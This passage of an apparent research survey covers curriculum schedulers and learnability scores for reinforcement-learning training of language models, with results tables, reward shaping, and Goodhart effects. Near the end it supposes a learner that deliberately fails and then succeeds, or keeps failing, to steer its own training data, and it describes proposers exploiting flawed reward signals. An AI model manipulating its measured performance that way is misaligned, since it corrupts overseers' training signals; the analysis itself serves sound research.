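| Prioritized Level Replay with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
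| ACCEL with positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret estimates found levels that were hardly more learnable than random ones, and easier.

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly runs the current agent on thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest learnability scores for training. They compared it with training on random levels and with the regret-based methods in JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with several, and two grid worlds. To measure robustness, they ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on those where it did worst. With one robot, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but selecting by learnability gave clearly better results on the worst levels. Sampling for Learnability also did best with several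 robots and in both grid worlds, although in one of the grid worlds most methods did about equally well on a set of hand-designed levels.

The score needs the factor p when some candidate levels are impossible. Ranking levels by 1 − p alone worked about as well as the full score on JaxNav when every candidate was solvable, but it did badly with unrestricted candidates because it chose impossible levels.

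Much of the benefit came from leaving out levels that were already mastered or impossible, and the exact shape of the score mattered less. Treating all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good still beat every regret-based method on JaxNav and one of the grid worlds, though by a smaller margin. On JaxNav, a curve that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did better than one that peaked at 0.5.

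These tests avoided two difficulties that arise with language models. The robot had to reach the goal, so it couldn't succeed by guessing an answer. Extra attempts also took little time, because the simulator could run up to 25,000 environments in parallel. Training one robot took about 46 minutes with selected levels and 42 with random ones. In language-model training, generating attempts often takes longer than updating the model.

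### Self-Evolving Curriculum

Chen, Lu and colleagues treat each difficulty level as an arm of a bandit. After each training step, the scheduler updates a running average of the absolute advantage for every level it drew from, and samples levels with high averages more often. They tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on four kinds of problem. Countdown requires reaching a target number by arithmetic, Zebra puzzles require deductions from clues, and ARC-1D requires finding the rule behind a few examples. The fourth kind was school and competition mathematics. For the first three, they trained the models on the three easiest levels and tested them on a harder one.

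The table shows percentage accuracy on the harder puzzles and on three mathematics tests. "Random" means drawing problems in their original proportions, and "ordered" means going from easiest to hardest.

| Test | 3B random | 3B ordered | 3B curriculum | 7B random | 7B ordered | 7B curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, harder | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra, harder | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
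| ARC-1D, harder | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

With the smaller model, the curriculum beat random order on all six tests, by 6 to 7 points on the puzzles. With the larger model, random order did better on three of the six. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle harder problems and so needs less guidance. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem, though the gains there look large in relative terms. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the table has no margins of error.

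The curriculum also helped when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on all three puzzles together, with a separate arm for each combination of puzzle and difficulty. Accuracy on the harder Zebra puzzles was 31.2 per cent with the curriculum and 25.4 with random order, and on ARC-1D it was 32.7 and 25.1. Accuracy on harder Countdown problems collapsed partway through training with random order, but not with the curriculum.

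The puzzle experiments also gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the correct format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale between rewards of 0.1 and 1. If all the answers in a group are wrong and half have the correct format, the average absolute advantage is 1, the same as for a problem the model solves half the time. The scheduler would therefore give full credit to a level where the model was learning only the format.

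### SPEED-RL

Zhang and colleagues justify choosing intermediate problems by the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. For N attempts at a problem with a success rate below 1/4 or above 3/4, they prove that

signal-to-noise ratio < 4N p(1 − p)

The ratio therefore goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Like the bounds on information gain, this bound works in only one direction. Very easy and very hard problems give poor gradients, but an intermediate success rate doesn't guarantee a good gradient. If the model can only guess the answer to a question, no change to its parameters raises the expected reward, so the true gradient and the ratio are both zero.

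Their method saves time by making fewer attempts at unpromising problems. It first generates four to eight attempts at each problem. If these include at least one success and one failure, it generates more, up to a total of 24, and trains on all of them. With four attempts in the first round, a problem at p = 0.5 passes 88 per cent of the time and one at p = 0.02 passes 8 per cent. The guessed four-choice question passes 68 per cent of the time.

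Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three collections of problems. They added their method to two training algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others and normally uses every problem. DAPO already discards groups of attempts that all got the same result, but only after generating all the attempts. The table shows how many hours the 7-billion-parameter model had to train on the DeepScaleR collection to reach a target accuracy.

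| Test and target | RLOO | RLOO with screening | DAPO | DAPO with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out DAPO problems, 45% | 12.6 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH500, 80% | 11.1 | 2.9 | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| AMC 2023, 55% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| AIME, 18% | 9.7 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 2.2 |

Screening made training 3.3 times faster on average across all the models, collections and tests. The speed-ups are provisional, because the preprint opens with a notice dated 5 September 2025 that it contains an issue under investigation and that "results and conclusions may change". They also measure only the time to reach a fixed target and don't show that screening leads to a better final model.

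### Problems that the model solves but doesn't learn

A few successes don't guarantee that a model can learn a problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model answered it correctly at least once during training but still succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time once accuracy on separate test problems had levelled off. They trained each model three times, and the first two columns of figures count only problems that fell into the same group every time, so the rows don't add up to 100 per cent.

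| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No correct answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion parameters | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |

About half of the hard problems with correct answers never improved. A scheduler that uses the learnability score would treat a learnable and an unlearnable problem alike if both had a success rate of 5 per cent.

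Chen, He and Zhao tested several explanations. Unlearnable problems might yield too few correct attempts, so they made every group contain exactly one success and seven failures, reusing old successes where necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly, and the unlearnable ones still didn't improve. The gap also remained when they used groups of 64 attempts, trained on correct solutions from another model, or relaxed the limits that GRPO places on each update. They then asked GPT-5 to write similar problems and to split the originals into smaller steps. The model being trained learned many of the new problems, but this hardly helped with the originals.

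Two measurements suggest how the unlearnable problems differed from the others. Gradients from correct attempts at them had little in common with gradients from other problems, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over. GPT-5-mini also rated the reasoning in these correct attempts as worse. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region. It wrongly described the region as a flat square, made further mistakes and still reached the correct answer, 32. Such a success counts fully towards p but gives the model no method it could reuse. With much longer training, the success rate on some unlearnable problems jumped, but accuracy on the separate test problems fell, which suggests memorisation.

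### Problems beyond the model's reach

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, the learnability score is zero and GRPO gets no signal from the problem. The model can still learn to solve it by training on other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR makes some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Later in training, the model lost the ability to solve some of these, along with some problems the original model could solve.

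*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar trade-off when training concentrates on hard problems. The average success rate on those problems barely rose, even when training ran four times as long. But among problems that the original model could not solve, the share with at least one success in 128 attempts grew steadily. Across all problems, that share fell, mainly because the model could no longer solve some problems it had been able to solve before.

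Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt every problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability, then chose 10 problems it rarely solved and 10 just beyond its ability. They trained the model briefly on worked solutions from a teacher, continued with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR.

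The original models failed 538 problems, counting each model's problems separately, and 226 of these became solvable. The total unsolved fell only to 350, so about 38 problems that the original models could solve must have become unsolvable. The main comparison has no version that used the teacher's solutions without the later choice of problems, so the source of the gain is unclear. Whatever the source, a scheduler that used the learnability score would have given almost no training to the 10 problems just out of reach.

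### Problems the model already solves

The score is also zero when every attempt succeeds, yet correct solutions can differ in quality. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, used only questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had answered correctly eight times out of eight. They ranked each question's eight solutions, either by the model's own judgements or by entropy, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The entropy ranking favoured solutions that the model had written with the least uncertainty about each next word.

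On long sums, the original model got 10.6 per cent right. Imitating correct solutions without a ranking raised this to 19.4 per cent, and the best ranking method, which used entropy, raised it to 29.3 per cent. The same method still reached 22.4 per cent when all the training sums were easier than the test sums. Some of the training questions may not have been fully mastered, since a model with a true success rate of 90 per cent on a question gets it right in all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. But the result on easier sums suggests that practice on almost mastered questions can improve performance on harder ones, a benefit that p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, doesn't measure.

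On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the source of the ranking mattered more. The original model scored 67.8 per cent. Rankings from a much larger model raised its score to 75.5 per cent, and entropy rankings raised it to 71.2. With the model's own judgements, one training method raised the score to 69.3 per cent and another lowered it to 55.4. The model's judgements slightly disagreed with those of the larger model, so training often favoured the worse solution.

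### Success rates against measured gains

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) directly tested whether success rates predict improvement. Duan compared two 1.5-billion-parameter base models with 18 further-trained versions of them, most of which other groups had released. Duan estimated success rates on up to 1,532 competition problems, mostly from 256 attempts by the base model and 64 by each trained version. A problem's gain is the difference between the base model's success rate and the trained version's.

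A weak correlation might only mean that gains are random. Duan therefore measured how well different training runs agreed on which problems improved, and used this to estimate the highest correlation that any predictor could reach. Among problems that the base models solved less than about 10 per cent of the time, this limit was above 0.9. The success rate correlated with the gain at only 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other, so it accounted for about 4 and 10 per cent of the predictable variation. The success rate of a larger model from the same family correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.52 and 0.45.

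For one base model, Duan also reports correlations at higher success rates. These compare only rankings, and below one half the learnability score ranks problems in the same order as p. Above one half it reverses the order, so the correlation changes sign. This gives the following correlations for the learnability score:

| Success rate before training | Number of problems | Correlation of the learnability score with the gain |
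|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 156 | 0.14 |
| 10–50% | 192 | 0.11 |
| 50–100% | 543 | 0.79 |

The score works well for problems that the model already solves more than half the time, largely because a problem at 95 per cent can gain at most 5 points. It is little better than guessing for problems below one half, which is where a scheduler must choose which hard problems to train on. The success rate before training predicted the success rate afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the three groups, so it can seem informative to anyone who checks final accuracy instead of improvement.

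Duan measured gains on problems kept out of training, so the study shows which problems the model gets better at, but not which are best to train on. Training on a problem could help the model solve others even if it improves little on that one. Duan also cites a controlled comparison in which no method of selecting attempts reliably beat uniform sampling, and suggests that weak signals such as the success rate are one reason.

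A scheduler can instead measure the change in success directly. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) multiplies the room left for improvement by the rise in reward during early training, counting any fall as zero:

score = (1 − r̄_early) × max(0, Δ)

Here r̄_early is the average early reward and Δ is the measured change. The combination worked better than either factor alone. For a question the model can only guess, Δ is zero on average, but the average score is positive because chance rises count and falls are treated as zero. Suppose Δ is the difference between two measured success rates, each from eight attempts. The guessed question would then score about 0.07 on average, and a problem whose true success rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent would score about 0.13. With 64 attempts per measurement, the averages would be about 0.02 and 0.09, but the model would have to write eight times as many solutions.

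## Can a system collect progress rewards without getting better?

The score in *Beyond Solvability* does not count falls in reward, so a model could get credit for the same progress more than once by forgetting a skill and relearning it. Whether this works depends on which tasks the scheduler measures and how it handles negative changes.

### Why cycles earn nothing on a fixed test set

Suppose a scheduler measures the model's loss on the same test set after every training step. Let L_t be the loss after step t, and let the reward for that step be the signed decrease, L_{t−1} − L_t, which is negative if the loss rises. Over T steps the rewards add up to

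(L_0 − L_1) + (L_1 − L_2) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L_0 − L_T

When the rewards are added up, every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. The total reward therefore equals the total improvement, and a model that ends with the loss it started with receives a total reward of zero, however much the loss moved in between. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) used the same cancellation to show that a scheduler maximises its total reward by maximising the model's final scores.

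Measurement errors also cancel if the scheduler uses each measured loss twice, as the "after" value of one step and the "before" value of the next. Only the errors in the first and last measurements then affect the total reward. If the scheduler instead draws new test examples for every comparison, the total error is zero on average, but its variance grows as training goes on.

Reinforcement-learning researchers met a similar problem in reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards as guidance. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away, and it ended up circling its starting point (quoted in a lecture by Klassen, 2016). *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) contains the standard remedy.

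In Klassen's example, every step has a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. If a step back also subtracts 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

The general version gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, it adds to the reward

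γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Over a whole run these additions telescope to −Φ of the starting state, provided the potential is zero at the end or discounting makes the last term vanish. The agent can't change where it starts, so the additions leave the ranking of its possible strategies as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can make a worse strategy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

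*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) applied the theorem to schedulers. Its "teacher" is a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses, for example, which tasks a student model trains on. The teacher loses one point per step until the student reaches a target performance, and its reward also includes the change in the student's performance. Performance is the potential here, so if it falls and then returns to its starting level, the teacher gains nothing from the added term and still loses a point per step. The paper leaves out the discount factor γ, so the guarantee is exact only for a teacher that values later rewards as much as early ones.

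The same idea can be applied to curiosity bonuses. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a way to convert any bonus into potential form, so that an agent can't exploit it after converging to an optimal strategy, though it still can while learning.

Developers sometimes want the extra reward to change the objective. *Tev* (2026) rewards language-model agents for partial progress on long tasks, using differences in a potential that equals 1 only when the finished work passes its check. An attempt that ends halfway keeps the reward for getting there, so the total reward now depends on how a failed attempt ends. An agent that goes backwards still loses the reward it gained by going forwards. This is progress within a task rather than improvement from training, but the reward is calculated in the same way.

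### Two skills that overwrite each other

The cancellation works only if the scheduler counts every change, including declines in skills it isn't training. Suppose a model has two skills, A with a loss of 1.0 and B with a loss of 0.5. Each phase lowers the trained skill's loss from 1.0 to 0.5 and raises the other's from 0.5 to 1.0. The scheduler alternates between the skills for ten phases, starting with A. The combined loss stays at 1.5, and after the tenth phase both losses are back where they began.

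| What the scheduler counts as progress | Reward per phase | Total after ten phases |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change on both skills | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Signed change on the trained skill, from the start to the end of the phase | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Change on the trained skill since the end of its previous training phase | 0.5 in the first phase, then 0 | 0.5 |
| Change on each skill, with rises in loss counted as zero | 0.5 + 0 | 5.0 |
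| Absolute change on both skills | 0.5 + 0.5 | 10.0 |

Self-prediction gain belongs in the second row. Its fresh example comes from the trained task, so its score leaves out the damage to the other skill. Real skills rarely overwrite each other completely, but partial forgetting produces the same false progress on a smaller scale.

Matiisen and colleagues used the third row's measure for reinforcement learning, where testing every task after every step would take too long. When the scheduler returns to A, it compares A's new score with its score when training on A last stopped, so relearning adds no reward. The total is still 0.5 too high in this example, because A's last recorded score dates from phase nine and phase ten has since undone that learning. This error doesn't grow with the number of cycles. For supervised learning, they used the first row's measure and tested all the tasks on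 a held-out set.

### Why some schedulers count forgetting as progress

OpenAI researchers saw such cycles in a large experiment. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in the video game Minecraft to fetch any of 107 items on request. The scheduler measured progress on each item as the difference between a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate. One version counted only increases, while the other used the absolute difference, so items with falling success rates also got more training.

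With the version that counted only increases, the number of items the agent could fetch kept dropping sharply and then recovering. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the drops with an example. As the agent gets better at fetching saplings, the scheduler assigns them more often. The agent then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface items, so the scheduler assigns those more often too. Meanwhile, the agent forgets how to fetch underground items, but the scheduler doesn't count the decline. After 1,000 to 2,000 optimiser steps, the success rate underground starts to rise again, the scheduler counts this as progress, and the agent relearns what it had forgotten.

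The absolute version detected the decline early and had the agent practise underground items before it lost the ability to obtain them. That agent obtained 82 items with a success rate above 5 per cent, compared with 79 for the other version. These totals don't show how much the second agent lost during each drop, so they understate the difference between the two. Uniform sampling with the same kind of exploration bonus reached about 70. Each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, and the published comparison has one run per method, although Kanitscheider and colleagues report that runs varied little.

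Matiisen and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a small problem, teaching a recurrent network to add numbers of up to nine digits. Almost all of their schedulers did better when they chose tasks by the absolute slope of the learning curve. The versions with absolute values beat the best hand-made curriculum when a single setting controlled the length of both numbers, but when the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. These results are averages of only three runs. Most of the schedulers average the signed changes before taking the absolute value, so some of the noise cancels.

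*CURIOUS* (2018) tested how a simulated robot arm recovers from sudden damage. The robot learns to reach for targets and to push, lift and stack cubes. It spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself, and it chooses skills to practise in proportion to the absolute change in their success rates, with some random choices mixed in. After about 237,500 episodes, the researchers shifted the robot's perception of one cube, which ruined a skill it had mastered. The robot regained 95 per cent of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for a robot that chose skills at random. The difference was statistically significant over ten trials of each. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the absolute value, because a scheduler that counted only improvements might also have beaten random choice once the skill began to recover.

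Although absolute progress rewards cycles the most in the two-skill example, it prevents them in these schedulers because they use it to decide what to practise next. A skill that is getting worse receives more practice, stops getting worse, and loses its high score. None of the three systems trained a scheduler to maximise total absolute progress over a run. A scheduler trained that way would have an incentive to let skills decay, because it would be rewarded for both the decline and the recovery.

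Absolute values also can't reveal forgetting on a task the agent doesn't attempt. Pappalardo and colleagues' scheduler for Craftax fits a line to at most seven recent success rates for each goal, and it keeps the old slope until the agent attempts the goal again. If the agent forgot a mastered goal whose slope was near zero, the slope would stay near zero until the scheduler randomly picked that goal again. The random choices in *CURIOUS* serve partly to detect such forgetting.

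Curiosity based on plain prediction error can also reward relearning. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) explains that in games with several stages, such as *James Bond*, the prediction network can forget an earlier stage while it learns a later one. The reward for returning to the earlier stage then rises again.

### What it costs to choose the highest score

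A scheduler that counts every change correctly still has to work with noisy measurements, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose each candidate's score S is its true progress G plus an independent error E. Both are normally distributed around zero, G with a standard deviation of 1 and E with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and true progress contributes one-fifth of it. For normal variables, the expected progress behind a score s is the same fraction of the score:

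E[G | S = s] = s · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = s/5

The remaining question is how high the top score will be. For n draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum as

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.5 for 100. Multiplying this by √5, the standard deviation of the scores, gives the expected top score. Dividing that score by 5 gives the expected progress for the top-scoring draw.

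| Candidates | Top score | True progress of the candidate chosen | True progress of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Searching ten times as many candidates raises the score by 2.2 but true progress by only 0.4. The scheduler would have to search roughly 150,000 candidates to reach a true progress of 2.0.

Repeating measurements is more efficient here than searching more candidates. If the scheduler measures each of 10 candidates four times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 1, and the winner delivers about 1.09. The winner among 100 candidates measured once each delivers only slightly more, and finding it takes 100 measurements instead of 40.

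Statisticians would correct the scores by shrinking them towards the average, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as using a Bayes estimate. In the example, this corrects how much progress the scheduler expects but doesn't change its choice, because every score shrinks by the same factor. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 implies an expected progress of 0.6, while a score of 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 implies 0.8, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

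The loss from selecting lucky scores is a mild form of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this form regressional Goodhart and gives the same formula for a measured reward that equals the true reward plus noise. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, pushing the measured reward higher would always raise the true reward, but more slowly. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or something else was also going wrong.

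### When stronger selection erases the gain

The shape of the error distribution matters most when selecting only the very highest-scoring candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the true goal changes as selection narrows to an ever smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by a measure that equals the goal plus independent error.

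The reason for their results is clear with two candidates, one with a true progress of 1 and one with 0. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the better candidate is about 11 times as likely as the other to score near 10, and the ratio keeps growing for higher scores. A very high score is then strong evidence of real progress. If the error instead has a heavy tail, where its probability density is proportional to its size to the power −3.5, the better candidate is 1.45 times as likely to score near 10 and only 1.04 times as likely to score near 100. A score near 100 is then almost entirely error, and the candidate that received it is close to average.

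El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved what follows from this when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed error, which lies between the two cases, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which stricter selection doesn't help. They call this weak Goodhart. With heavy-tailed error, the expected goal rises, then falls, and finally returns to the value it had with no selection. They call this strong Goodhart, because stricter selection makes the outcome worse over part of the range. A scheduler with heavy-tailed error could therefore do worse by taking the top 1 in 1,000 candidates than by taking the top half.

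They also suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed cases. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the distributions. When the goal also had a heavy tail, though thinner than the error's, selection became harmful only when it was far stricter.

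If the goal has a heavier tail than the measurement error, selection remains useful however strict it is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign. For learning progress, it would mean that a few candidates are far more useful than the rest, and that equally large measurement errors are rarer than such candidates.

All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful when, for instance, the gradients of useless data vary more than those of useful data. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They found that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, and they constructed a case with heavy-tailed error in which too much selection does harm. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the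 worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected goal can fall without limit even though the errors average zero for every value of the goal.

These results are mathematical and don't draw on measured errors from a learning-progress signal. Without such measurements, a developer can't tell whether taking the top 1 per cent of candidates is safe, so clipping extreme scores, as Graves and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution. When developers train a generator to produce high-scoring tasks, the selection can become much stricter than picking the best of 100.

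### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Even perfect tracking of gains and losses guarantees improvement only in the quantity being measured. In the main experiment of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the model attempted each problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. This reward isn't a learning-progress signal, because it doesn't compare the model with its earlier self, but the experiment shows that strong optimisation can raise a measure while the model becomes less accurate.

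Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on the mathematics problems in DAPO-17k and tested on three sets of competition problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers, or better. Then its test accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. The rewards also agreed less often with those a correct answer key would have given.

He et al. explain both phases by the same process, in which training makes the most common answer more common whether or not it is right. Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong and makes up 40 per cent of attempts. If each round of training doubles its odds, its share rises to 57, 73 and then 84 per cent. The reward rises too, while correct answers become rarer. On problems where the most common answer is right, the same process raises accuracy, which accounts for the early gains.

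Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, and two rewards for low entropy led to repetitive text. Changing the settings mostly changed when accuracy fell. Even with the most stable combination He and colleagues found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

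Putting agreement into potential form would not have prevented this. The signed changes in agreement would have added up exactly to the total rise in agreement, and that rise was real. Telescoping prevents a system from being rewarded twice for the same improvement, but the system can still be rewarded for the wrong improvement if the test set measures the wrong thing.

A learner that can influence its own measured performance could also influence its training data. It could fail at a task and then succeed, which would produce a high progress score and bring it more of that task, or fail steadily, which could make the task look unlearnable and bring it less. No experiment described here has shown a learner doing this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that algorithms can change the data they later receive, but their only support is a toy simulation of a recommendation system whose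 suggestions alter a user's preferences. Among 100,000 settings of that system, the one that scored highest on a measure that underestimated this influence scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

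## What happens when a model is trained to generate tasks that score well?

A scheduler can choose only among existing data, which limits the harm a flawed signal can do. If ten tasks in a pool of 10,000 have misleadingly high scores, the scheduler can at worst keep drawing those ten. A proposer trained on the same signal can keep writing new tasks with misleadingly high scores. Suppose one in 1,000 of its tasks exploits the flaw at first, and each round of training doubles the odds of writing such a task. About half of its tasks exploit the flaw after ten rounds, and 97 per cent after 15. The proposer can also produce tasks that nobody would have put in a dataset.

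Systems that train a proposer mostly use the same loop, known as self-play:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. A program discards tasks that fail basic checks.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, and the program marks the answers.
4. Training makes the solver's correct attempts more likely.
5. Training makes the proposer's high-scoring tasks more likely.

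The proposer and solver can be separate models or one model with two different prompts.

### Three rewards for the proposer

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, uses one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task is based on a short Python program. The solver has to find the program's output, its input or the program itself, and the system checks the answer by running the code. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's measured success rate, if s is above 0 and below 1. R-Zero (2025) also favours tasks near the solver's current ability. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Zero as using separate models for the two roles, a majority vote among the solver's answers instead of an external checker, and a penalty for repetition.

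Unlike p(1 − p), the reward 1 − s keeps rising as tasks get harder, until the solver fails every attempt. With eight attempts at a task whose true success rate is p, and no reward if all eight fail, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. A four-choice question that the solver can only guess has p = 0.25, so its average is close to the maximum.

Two newer systems instead reward the proposer for the solver's progress on chosen reference problems. SOAR, introduced by Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, trains copies of the solver on the proposed tasks and measures how much the copies improve. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients, without training copies.

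| Reward | Formula | What receives a score | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Absolute Zero) | 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1 | Each task | None beyond the solver's attempts |
| Measured gain (SOAR) | Accuracy after training a copy − accuracy before | Each group of 64 tasks | 16 short training runs per step |
| Gradient alignment (CompassPlay) | cos(g, g_ref) | Each task with 0 < s < 1 | One gradient per scored task, plus the reference gradient |

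### Measuring the gain with copies of the solver

Sundaram and colleagues wanted to help a model learn from problems it can't yet solve. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts, and kept half for testing. The proposer, which generates tasks, started as a copy of the same model and never saw the hard problems.

At each step, the proposer writes 256 tasks with answers, which the program divides into four groups. The program trains four copies of the solver on each group for ten updates, then tests every copy on 64 of the hard training problems. It rewards every task in a group with the group's average gain in accuracy and discards the copies. If the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, a trained copy replaces the solver. Later gains are measured against this new solver, so the proposer can't keep earning reward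 for the same improvement. The measurement is coarse, since one percent of 64 problems is less than one problem.

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with a difficulty reward, which they call a learnability reward. This reward was 1 − s if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded and zero otherwise. They then drew 128 tasks from each proposer and trained new solvers on these tasks and the hard problems. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that these solvers solved at least once in 32 attempts, with standard deviations.

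| Training data | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| With tasks from the difficulty reward | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| With tasks from measured gain on MATH | 19.1 ± 3.7 | – | 9.0 ± 4.0 |
| With tasks from measured gain on HARP | – | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

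Proposers rewarded for measured gain did better on the collection they were trained for than those rewarded for difficulty, and their results varied less. The wide spread under the difficulty reward came largely from one of the three proposers, whose tasks brought little or no progress on any collection. The other two produced very effective tasks. Three proposers are too few to show how often such a failure would happen.

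The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of tasks. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of questions contains. Sets of 128 questions from the untrained proposer scored 34.9, compared with 32.0 and 34.7 from proposers trained on measured gain and 10.8 from those trained on difficulty.

Correct answers don't explain the advantage of measured gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated the answers correct for 36.5 per cent of the tasks from measured gain and 55.5 per cent of those from the difficulty reward. It rated 70.0 per cent of the measured-gain tasks as well posed, meaning complete and solvable, compared with 63.5 per cent of the difficulty-reward tasks. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that variety and coherent questions matter more than correct answers when a solver is stuck. That is plausible, but they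 didn't vary correctness while keeping the questions the same.

Some solvers did about as well with tasks from the untrained proposer as with tasks from the trained one. Training the proposer mainly made good results more reliable on MATH and HARP, and made less difference on OlympiadBench.

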